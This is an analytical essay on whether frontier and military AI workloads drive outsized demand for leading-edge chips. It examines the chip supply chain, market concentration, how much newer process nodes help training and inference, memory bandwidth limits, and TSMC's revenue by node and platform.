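# Do military and frontier AI workloads create outsized demand for the most advanced chips?

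## What the question asks and how an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI developers run thousands of them in data centres for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce outputs. Only a handful of companies can make the parts. Many writers on technology and security therefore argue that AI, including military AI, concentrates demand on the most advanced chips and so makes the supply of computing power fragile.

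Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, gives a typical version of the argument. Many people believe that the country with the better AI could gain decisive economic and military advantages, AI depends on advanced semiconductors, and Taiwan produces virtually all of them. *Semiconductors and National Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats a starker military warning from a commission that Congress established. The commission wrote that an adversary that suddenly cut off American access to cutting-edge chips "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare."

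The argument combines three claims, and each could be true even if the others are false. The frontier claim is that developers of the most capable general-purpose models use an outsized share of the most advanced chips produced. The military claim is that armed forces also create large demand for these chips. The vulnerability claim is that AI computing is exposed to disruption because all this demand depends on so few suppliers.

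Evidence for the military claim often shows only that armed forces depend on advanced chips, which they can do while buying very few. The commission's warning is about what armed forces would lose without the chips, and it gives no reason to think that they buy many. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) describes the Pentagon as a low-volume customer, poorly placed to make demands on an industry that relies on high-volume sales. The same study concludes that the Pentagon will need continuing access to leading-edge chips, for instance to put more computing into munitions and drones without using more energy.

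The vulnerability claim also implies that AI narrowed the supply chain, which needs a separate check because suppliers may be few for reasons older than the AI boom. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) attributes this decline to repeated cycles of boom and overbuilding, which bankrupted one company after another. Smartphones also used far more advanced logic than AI chips did for a long time. AI may have inherited a narrow supply chain and then increased the demand on it, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI made the chain narrow.

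### From design to server

In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie divide chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Assemblers then build the chips into servers.

Nvidia leads the design business, and AMD competes with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. Engineers at these companies decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in detail and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. The layout fits only one process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) because it relies on design information that the factory supplies for its own process. A designer that lost access to its factory could not simply send the same files to another one, and designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

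The layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The industry measures factory capacity in wafers per month. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, a kind of stencil with the pattern for one layer. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, etching removes the material under the gaps, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Between these cycles, the foundry implants other substances to change the silicon's electrical properties, polishes the surface flat and adds metal wiring. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust can destroy a chip. The yield, the share of chips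 without defects, determines how many usable chips each wafer produces.

The most intricate layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it spent more than €6 billion on researching them over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Few factories run these processes, and a new one takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimated that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants supported. The newest designs, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, use the 3 nm process, according to CNAS.

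Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with vertical connections running through the silicon. A die is a single chip cut from a wafer. The stacks sit beside the processor and feed it data, and during inference the speed of that flow strongly affects the chip's performance. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats memory and packaging as no less important than the computing die. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so when memory makers expand HBM production, they give up more gigabytes of ordinary memory than they gain in HBM.

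Packaging joins the logic die and the HBM stacks. TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring that keeps the connections short and dense. Nvidia's H100, for example, combines one GPU with six HBM stacks, although only five are active in most versions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS, although there are alternatives such as EMIB, which does a similar job without a large interposer.

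Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia owns no chip factories. According to its annual report for fiscal year 2026, it gets wafers from TSMC and Samsung and memory from all three HBM makers, uses CoWoS for packaging, and relies on Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of firms' squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

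| Step | Main firms | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms with 74% of the market | 2,030 |
| EUV machines | ASML | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC chiefly; 92% of fabrication in Taiwan | none given |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with about 90% | 8,100 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is about 2.4 for HBM and 1.2 for packaging. The packaging index is 90 squared, based on one market-research estimate of a 90 percent share. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so that share makes sense only if the estimate also counts rival methods, and the figure is therefore rough. EUV requires no estimate because ASML is the only supplier.

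Such concentration can do harm by raising prices or by cutting off supply. Akimitsu starts from a standard result in economics: a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal refined almost entirely by China, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a doubling of its price would hardly matter, and the danger is losing the supply. Akimitsu extends this to chokepoints in general, but it fits HBM less well, because HBM buyers are exposed to both dangers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. At that share, a 10 percent rise in HBM prices adds nearly 7 percent to the cost of the components.

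### Where "most advanced" begins

Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm, and a smaller number means a newer generation with more and smaller transistors. The number no longer measures a physical length. ASML's standard EUV machines print features with a resolution of 13 nm, and chipmakers use them for 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. A product's node label can also differ from the one used in the manufacturer's accounts. TSMC counts its "4 nm" variants as part of the 5 nm generation, according to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. This group includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

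Definitions of "advanced" and "leading-edge" chips vary. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many components AI chips use, counts wafers from TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm classes. TSMC calls everything from 7 nm down "advanced". The National Academies define leading-edge as less than 10 nm, and by that definition the United States had none of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2022. TSMC's first Arizona factory has since begun to make 4 nm chips. Mature nodes, roughly 28 nm and above, still account for most chips by number.

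The answer depends on which chips count as "advanced". TSMC (2026) reported that 2 nm chips brought in 3 percent of its second-quarter wafer revenue, 3 nm chips 30 percent, 5 nm chips 33 percent and 7 nm chips 11 percent. The company counts all four classes as advanced, for a total of 77 percent. The 5 nm class and newer made up 66 percent, and the 3 nm class and newer 33 percent. If one customer's orders were all for 3 nm chips and made up 15 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, that customer would account for 19 percent of "advanced" revenue under the widest definition and 45 percent under the narrowest. Because AI accelerators come mostly from the 5 nm and 3 nm classes, "leading edge" without a qualifier is best kept for the 5 nm class and newer.

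A process node describes only the logic die, so it leaves out HBM and packaging. Nvidia's H200 is an older chip than Blackwell or Rubin, but it draws on the same constrained manufacturing capacity, as CNAS notes in arguing against its export to China. A chip's demand for HBM and packaging is better judged by how much of each it needs than by the age of its logic.

### Four meanings of "outsized"

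A buyer's demand can be outsized in at least four senses, and disputes about AI and chips often come from mixing them.

The simplest measure is share of capacity, the fraction of all leading-edge wafers, HBM or CoWoS output that the buyer takes. Share of growth is the fraction of the increase in output over some period that goes to the buyer. Proportion compares the buyer's share of chips with its size by another measure, such as its share of the economy or of all electronics sales. Effect at the margin is the difference the buyer makes by being in the market, meaning who goes without because of it and how far it moves the price. None of these measures has a natural threshold, so anyone who uses one has to say where "outsized" starts.

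A hypothetical foundry's newest production line makes 100,000 wafers a month. An AI company buys 4,000 and phone makers buy the rest. A year later the line makes 110,000 a month, but the AI company and the phone makers both want more than before, and their orders exceed the output. The AI company offers a higher price and gets all the wafers it ordered.

| Wafers a month | Year one, bought | Year two, wanted | Year two, bought |
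|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 4,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Phone makers | 96,000 | 104,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 116,000 | 110,000 |

In year two the AI company takes 11 percent of capacity, which few people would call outsized. But it also takes 8,000 of the 10,000 additional wafers, or 80 percent of the growth. If it had stayed at 4,000 wafers, total orders would have been 108,000, and the line could have filled them all with a little capacity left over. Its extra demand created a shortage that left the phone makers 6,000 wafers short and pushed up the price. Its demand is therefore outsized when measured by growth or by effect at the margin, but not by share of capacity. Whether it is out of proportion depends on the company's share of the combined sales of the foundry's customers, which the table does not give. Taking 11 percent of the wafers is a great deal for a company with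 2 percent of those sales, but rather little for one with 20 percent.

Real foundries do not auction their capacity. TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even when they pay less, and CNAS adds that long-term contracts can make capacity unavailable at any price. Both practices protect some established buyers and probably shift the shortage onto smaller ones. Still, the example is close to Epoch AI's account of advanced logic in 2024 and 2025, when AI chip designers used a modest part of the supply and could get more by outbidding other customers. HBM and CoWoS are different because almost all of their output already goes into AI chips. There, AI demand indirectly displaces phone and PC makers, who need ordinary DRAM. Some types of ordinary DRAM rose in price by more than 600 percent in 2025.

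These tests need different kinds of evidence. Component estimates are the most direct guide to share of capacity. Epoch AI multiplies chip sales by the parts in each chip for four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and puts everything else into a residual that mixes phone chips, idle capacity and modelling error. Chipmakers' quarterly accounts suit share of growth, but they count revenue while Epoch AI counts wafers, and TSMC's "high-performance computing" line includes PC and console processors as well as AI accelerators. Proportion requires a second set of figures for the buyer's size. For armed forces, that means budgets, contracts and the chips that investigators find inside weapons, because component estimates show who designed a chip but not who uses it, and a bank and a defence ministry may use the same cloud server on the same day. Prices, waiting times and the history of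 past shortages show effects at the margin. Engineering reasoning can explain why a buyer would want a newer node, but not how many wafers it will order. Vulnerability is separate from all four tests because it depends on how quickly anyone could replace a lost supplier, and the evidence for it comes from past disruptions and studies of a halt in Taiwanese production.

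## Why AI training and inference favour newer manufacturing processes

The engineering case for putting AI chips on the newest process starts from two premises. Newer nodes do more operations per joule of energy and per square millimetre of silicon, and a data centre can draw only so much electric power. One watt is one joule per second, so a site's output is a simple product:

*operations per second = power in watts × operations per joule*

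A site that already draws all the power it can get can increase its output only by using chips that do more computation per joule. A buyer with spare electricity can make up for an older process by running more chips, as Huawei's customers do in China. Multiplying power by operations per joule gives only the rate of arithmetic, however, and during inference a chip can spend most of its time waiting for memory.

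### What a new node adds

For each new process, TSMC states how a circuit would compare with the same circuit on an earlier process. The speed and power figures are alternatives, since a designer can run the circuit faster on the same power or at the same speed on less power. The last column of the table below converts the power saving into operations per joule.

| Step | Faster at equal power | Less power at equal speed | Logic density | Operations per joule |
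|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | up to 30% | 55% | 3× | 2.2× |
| N7 to N5 | 15% | 30% | 1.84× | 1.4× |
| N5 to N3E | about 20% | over 30% | about 1.6× | 1.4× |
| N3E to N2P | 18% | 36% | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| N2 to A14 (due 2028) | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2× | 1.4× |

The N5 row comes from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*. The first row spans two generations because a 10 nm process came in between. Since N5, the density gains have shrunk while the energy gains have held up, so a new node now helps a buyer who is short of power more than one who is short of silicon. Logic density overstates how much a whole chip shrinks. At 1.84 times the density, a block of pure logic takes up 46 percent less area, but TSMC expected a typical phone chip to shrink by only 35 to 40 percent, because its memory cells and analogue circuits shrink less.

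Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its accelerators and fills it with 100,000 5 nm-class chips, each drawing 1,000 watts and doing 4 trillion operations per joule. Together they do 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the designer moves the same chip to N3E and keeps its speed, each chip draws 700 watts, the site can power about 143,000 of them, and output rises by 43 percent. If the operator cannot get the extra 43,000 chips, it can run 100,000 of the N3E chips 20 percent faster instead.

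Both figures overstate the benefit, because part of an accelerator's power goes to memory and to links between chips, which a new logic process does little to improve. If memory and links used 30 percent of the power, moving to N3E would cut the draw to 790 watts and raise output by 27 percent.

Transistor density matters because lithography machines limit the size of a die. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that makes the case for older processes, puts the limit at about 830 square millimetres. It describes a 12 nm design intended to match Nvidia's H100, a 5 nm-class chip. The design reached the size limit with a peak of 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with the 756 trillion the article lists for the H100. Designers using an older process can add more dies, but each one needs packaging and connections.

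Power limits many data centres, though not always. Ma and Patterson (2026), of Google, write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that chips must deliver their performance within data-centre capacity, which power and space often constrain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) adds that expensive chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot power them. But in March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the main constraint had moved from packaging and power to the supply of logic and memory chips. An operator short of chips wants the most output from each one. A new node provides the 20 percent gain, plus whatever the designer can do with the extra transistors.

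### What an operation costs

Energy also enters the argument through the electricity bill. An owner's cost per operation has two parts:

*cost per operation = purchase price ÷ lifetime operations + energy per operation × energy price*

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in *AI Chips* (2020) that older nodes cost more to run than they save. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, published the paper. They argued that larger, slower transistors use so much electricity that older AI chips bring costs and slowdowns at least ten times those of the newest ones. They therefore considered it "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips.

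At recent chip prices, electricity costs alone cannot produce a gap of that size. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) spread the $350,000 price of a server with eight H100s over two years of continuous use, which comes to about $20 an hour. The server draws 5 kilowatts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which adds $1 an hour. A process that cut power use by 30 percent would save 30 cents of that $21. An older chip with the same purchase cost per operation would have to use about 190 times as much energy to raise the total cost tenfold.

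Much of the disagreement probably comes from which chip price is used. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* describes a CSET cost model that estimated what the foundry charged for a large chip in 2020: $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. (The 5 nm wafer cost 82 percent more but held about 1.8 times as many chips.) On Yuan and Long's assumptions, one H100 and its share of the server use about $2,200 of electricity in two years. That is nine times the foundry's price for a 5 nm chip, but one-twentieth of the roughly $44,000 that the buyer pays per GPU. Energy is therefore the main cost if one counts only the logic die besides it, but a minor one for a customer who also pays for memory, packaging, the server and Nvidia's margin.

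Later evidence suggests a smaller disadvantage for older chips than Khan and Mann found. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, with the newer Blackwell. It estimated that training costs about 50 percent more on Hopper. For inference, it found near parity on many workloads and an advantage of up to five times for Blackwell on the workloads that suit it best. However, both generations use TSMC's 5 nm class, so the comparison measures the cost of using an older design and provides little evidence about the cost of using an older node.

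Chiam and colleagues also found that rental prices for Hopper chips were still rising in early 2026, when the chips were almost two generations old, and CNAS cites two analyses with the same finding. Once an owner has paid for a chip, the only remaining cost is running it, which is about a dollar an hour for an H100 server. The owner has a reason to scrap it only when the site runs out of power, because the old chip is then using power that a newer chip could use. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. At a site with no spare power, keeping A100s instead of replacing them with B200s would therefore give up about two-thirds of the possible output, a much larger loss than the electricity bill.

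### When memory sets the speed

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ma and Patterson liken prefill to training because in both the chip does a lot of parallel arithmetic on the data it loads. During decode, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a Chinese open model.

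The roofline model turns this into a speed limit. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it to compare hardware of all kinds:

*attainable speed = the smaller of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

The two limits meet at the ridge point, which is peak compute divided by bandwidth. A workload with fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Yuan and Long calculate ridge points of 591 operations per byte for the H100, 584 for the B200 and 626 for Google's TPU v7. Decoding for a single user with one-byte parameters takes about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition.

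Generating each token with a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, requires reading 70 gigabytes from memory. On a chip with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, this takes at least 8.75 milliseconds regardless of the manufacturing process, which limits output to 114 tokens a second. If the chip also has the TPU v7's peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds. A newer process might halve the arithmetic time, but the user would not notice the difference.

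Energy use follows a similar pattern, with most of the useful energy here going into moving data. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a stack of HBM4, the latest generation, delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second on 40 watts, so reading 70 gigabytes takes about 1.7 joules. The arithmetic, at 1,000 watts for 0.03 milliseconds, takes 0.03 joules. A real chip also loses power in its idle circuits, where a newer node may help.

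Batching means decoding for many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so operations per byte rise with the number of users. But each user also has a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip must read every cache separately. Patel and Singh calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache for about 4,000 tokens of text. With 64 such users, the example chip reads 153 gigabytes per pass, which takes 19 milliseconds and yields 64 tokens. Output rises to about 3,300 tokens a second, 29 times as much as for one user. The arithmetic on the parameters now takes 2 milliseconds, still a tenth of the time spent reading memory.

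Long texts undo most of this gain. At 128,000 tokens, the cache grows to 42.9 gigabytes per user, so a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and serve two users, at a combined rate of only about 100 tokens a second. More HBM would help directly, unlike smaller transistors.

Many frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it even harder to keep the arithmetic units busy. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so each expert processes one thirty-second of the batch. Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units fully busy on this model. A server with eight H100s runs out of memory at about 2,200 users, and in measurements it used 0.6 percent of its peak arithmetic throughput.

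Large operators can avoid much of this waste by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling requests from thousands of users. DeepSeek used 144 chips for decoding and reached 20 to 25 percent of peak. The next table compares such pooling with small installations, all running DeepSeek-R1. The costs come from Yuan and Long, and the energy figures are calculated from their power and speed data.

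| System | Process | Users at once | Cost per million tokens | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with four Skymizer cards | 28 nm | 2 | $12 | 16 |
| Server with eight H100s | 5 nm class | 16 | $21 | 19 |
| Cluster of 96 H100s | 5 nm class | thousands | $0.26 | 0.2 |

Skymizer's HTX-301 is a decode chip made on a mature process with ordinary DRAM, so it needs no HBM, CoWoS or leading-edge logic. In a small office, it costs less per token than an H100 server and uses about as much energy. This small advantage could disappear in practice, because Skymizer supplied configurations and component prices for the comparison and the chip's speed is a rating. The gap between the HTX-301 and the cluster is too large to disappear for these reasons. The cluster's energy figure assumes 5 kilowatts per server, which is probably low for such heavily used chips, but even at twice that power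 the cluster would use less than a thirtieth of the HTX-301's energy per token.

The cluster's advantage comes mostly from batching, which helps only if the chip has enough arithmetic units to serve many users at once. The 28 nm chip has a ridge point of 36, so it would run short of arithmetic capacity at a batch size where an H100 still had plenty to spare. Frontier developers have enough users to fill large batches, and they also train their models, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The energy argument for newer nodes largely holds for these two kinds of work, but a hospital or ministry that runs one model for a few dozen people has much less to gain from them.

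Memory has also improved more slowly than logic. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found the same pattern across a wider set of chips, with computing speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years. Recent designs have devoted more resources to memory and to connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The agentic figure is based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

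### Which nodes AI chips actually use

If a newer node were decisive, designers of AI chips would have been the first to adopt each one. For years they were not.

| Accelerator | TSMC process | Generation | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4N | 5 nm | 2022 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4NP | 5 nm | 2024 |
| AMD MI350X | N3 | 3 nm | 2025 |
| Google TPU v7 | N3E | 3 nm | 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | 3 nm | 2025 |
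| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | 3 nm | 2026 |

TSMC's 3 nm family began to earn revenue in 2023, with phone and PC makers as its early customers. Apple used it for the iPhone's A17 processor and the Mac's M3. Nvidia's Blackwell came out the following year on the older generation. Chiam and colleagues explain that the first 3 nm variant had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, and that most customers waited for the cheaper N3E. Low yields hurt large dies most, because one defect ruins more silicon, and AI dies are among the largest made.

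AI accelerators now use the same generation of manufacturing process as phone chips from 2023 to 2025, but most do not use TSMC's newest node. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025, and phone makers are moving to it. Among the main AI chips, only AMD's MI400 has 2 nm compute dies, and other parts of it are made at 3 nm.

Blackwell also shows how much a designer can gain without changing process generation. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, offer 1.76 and 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not inflate it. Nvidia put two large dies in one package and raised the number of HBM stacks from five to eight. These changes use more silicon, memory and packaging per chip, which adds to demand for scarce components even though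 the node stayed the same.

### How much of the progress came from the node

Critics of the node argument say that number formats, chip architecture and packaging have contributed far more than smaller transistors. The best-known breakdown, in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), supports them. In it, the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, split a thousandfold rise in inference speed per chip over ten years into four factors. Later slides, published by the National Academies, extend the breakdown to the B200, covering a gain of about 5,000 times in 12 years.

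| Source of the gain | Ten years, to H100 | Twelve years, to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | – | 2× |

Shorter number formats let the chip calculate with 8 or 4 bits instead of the 32 it once used. A complex instruction performs a whole block of matrix arithmetic, which spreads the overhead of fetching the instruction over more work. Sparsity means skipping some multiplications by zero. Because the factors multiply, logarithms give the fairest measure of each one's share. By that measure, the manufacturing process accounts for about 13 percent of the total in both columns.

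That share is probably too low. TSMC's figures imply a gain of about 3.2 times in operations per joule from N16 to N5 alone, while Nvidia credits the process with 2.5 times over the longer span from 28 nm. Denser processes also supplied the many transistors needed by the units that carry out complex instructions, but Dally counts the gains from those units as architecture. The total is a peak that buyers do not fully get, because deployed language models do not use the sparsity feature, as Yuan and Long note. Some of the speed also came from drawing more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the improvements have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices.

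For a site limited by power, performance per watt is a more relevant comparison. The B200 is one process generation ahead of the 7 nm A100 and does about three times as much per watt. TSMC's figure for the efficiency gain from that process step is 1.4 times, which leaves a factor of about 2.1 for everything else. By this estimate, the newer process accounts for roughly a third of the gain, again on a logarithmic scale.

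*Defying Moore* uses a model to isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, or node. It divides a program's running time into parts that depend on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays within the chip. For language models, it assumes shares of 64, 26 and 10 percent. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up the arithmetic 14.5 times and shortens the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves bandwidth unchanged. The new running time is 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.34 of the old one, for a speedup of 2.9. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the speedup is only 1.45. Memory bandwidth is the main limit on these gains. A program that spent 90 percent of its time on memory could speed up by at most 11 percent on any new node.

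The shares come from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and could be higher or lower for today's mix of training and decoding. The performance model also measures speed per chip, so it does not cover a site with fixed power. Its table of scaling factors gives 5 nm and 3 nm the same power per transistor, whereas TSMC reports that 3 nm uses over 30 percent less power. The table draws on publications from 2017 and 2019, before anyone produced 3 nm chips in volume, so TSMC's figure is the better guide even though TSMC is the seller.

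The same article tests the effect of architecture by simulating a specialised 12 nm chip called Galileo. One version runs a set of standard benchmarks 2.5 times as fast as the 7 nm A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training, with six to seven times the performance per watt. A larger version is 1.4 times as fast as the H100 in inference but only 1.1 times as fast in training, and it is slower than the H100 when training BERT. Nobody has built Galileo, and the benchmarks include no large modern language model. Even if a physical chip matched these results, a designer with a better architecture would still want a newer node, because the two gains multiply. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that buyers without access to leading-edge nodes have alternatives than that buyers with access would stop using them.

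Epoch AI judges that by 2025 designers had taken most of the easy gains from shorter number formats, the largest item in Nvidia's list, because 4-bit numbers leave little room to shrink further. That makes the remaining sources of progress, including the node, more valuable than their past share suggests. This may be one reason Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved to 3 nm within about a year. TSMC had planned its 3 nm capacity mainly for phones and PCs, and by early 2026 it could not make enough wafers for all its customers.

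## What chipmakers' accounts show

Every quarter TSMC breaks down its revenue by process node and by platform, its term for the kind of product a chip goes into. AI accelerators belong to the high-performance computing (HPC) platform, which grew from 57 to 68 percent of revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
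| **Share of wafer revenue** | | | |
| 2 nm | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| 7 nm and below | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| **Share of total revenue** | | | |
| HPC | 57% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| Internet of things | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Automotive | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Consumer electronics and other | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The 2025 revenue and node shares come from TSMC (2025), and the platform shares from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand*. The middle column comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, read out the latest quarter's shares to investors in October, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) gives the same node shares in *台積電財報*,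 and EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) gives the same revenue.

The share of "advanced" nodes rose by only five points, but revenue within that group shifted toward the newest nodes. The 3 nm class and newer went from 23 to 41 percent of wafer revenue. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, every $100 of it in 2025 became $141 a year later, and the part from 3 nm and newer rose from $23 to $58. That increase would be about 85 percent of the growth. On the same assumption, revenue from 5 nm still rose slightly, although its share fell by nine points and TSMC was converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. These figures don't identify the buyers, and Heise notes that Apple and MediaTek also use the 3 nm class for phone chips.

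### How much of the growth came from HPC

The platform shares allow a more direct test of share of growth:

*HPC revenue, Q3 2025 = 57% × $33.10 billion = $18.9 billion*

*HPC revenue, Q3 2026 = 68% × $46.72 billion = $31.8 billion*

*HPC's share of growth = (31.8 − 18.9) ÷ (46.72 − 33.10) = 12.9 ÷ 13.6 = 95%*

Smartphone revenue barely changed, from $9.9 billion in the earlier quarter to $9.8 billion in the later one. Combined revenue from all platforms other than HPC grew by about $0.7 billion.

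TSMC rounds its shares to whole percentages, so HPC's true share of the growth could be anywhere from 92 to 98 percent. The choice of currency affects the result more, since the share falls to about 90 percent when calculated in Taiwanese dollars. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports revenue growth of 50.9 percent in Taiwanese dollars and 41.2 percent in US dollars, and attributes the gap to exchange rates.

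The choice of quarters also matters, because phone makers buy more chips towards the end of the year. HPC fell to 55 percent of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). HPC would account for more than all of the growth since then if the comparison started in that quarter. Comparing the same quarter in two years avoids most of this problem. Over the whole of 2025, HPC revenue grew by 48 percent and supplied roughly three-quarters of TSMC's growth, so the 95 percent figure comes from an exceptional year even by recent standards.

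### AI accelerators alone

HPC also includes the processors in PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue, the company's latest figure for accelerators alone. HPC as a whole made up 58 percent. If high-teens means 18 percent, accelerators brought in about $22 billion of the year's $122 billion in revenue, less than a third of the HPC total.

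This figure uses a narrow definition. According to TrendForce, a market-research firm, TSMC counts GPUs and custom AI chips that data centres use for training and inference, plus the HBM controllers that manage memory stacks. Wei told investors in October that the measure excludes server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. He also listed networking chips as a separate source of demand. TrendForce reports a much higher share, over a third of one quarter's revenue, for a broader category that includes AI chips in phones and other devices.

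The narrow definition greatly changes the result of the growth test. At 18 percent of revenue, accelerators would have earned TSMC about $6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In January, TSMC forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year, on average, from 2024 to 2029. Growth of 57 percent would have added $3.4 billion by the third quarter of 2026, or 25 percent of the company's total growth. To account for the whole rise in HPC, accelerator revenue would have had to triple in a year. Based on the accounts, accelerators' share of the growth could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to 95 percent.

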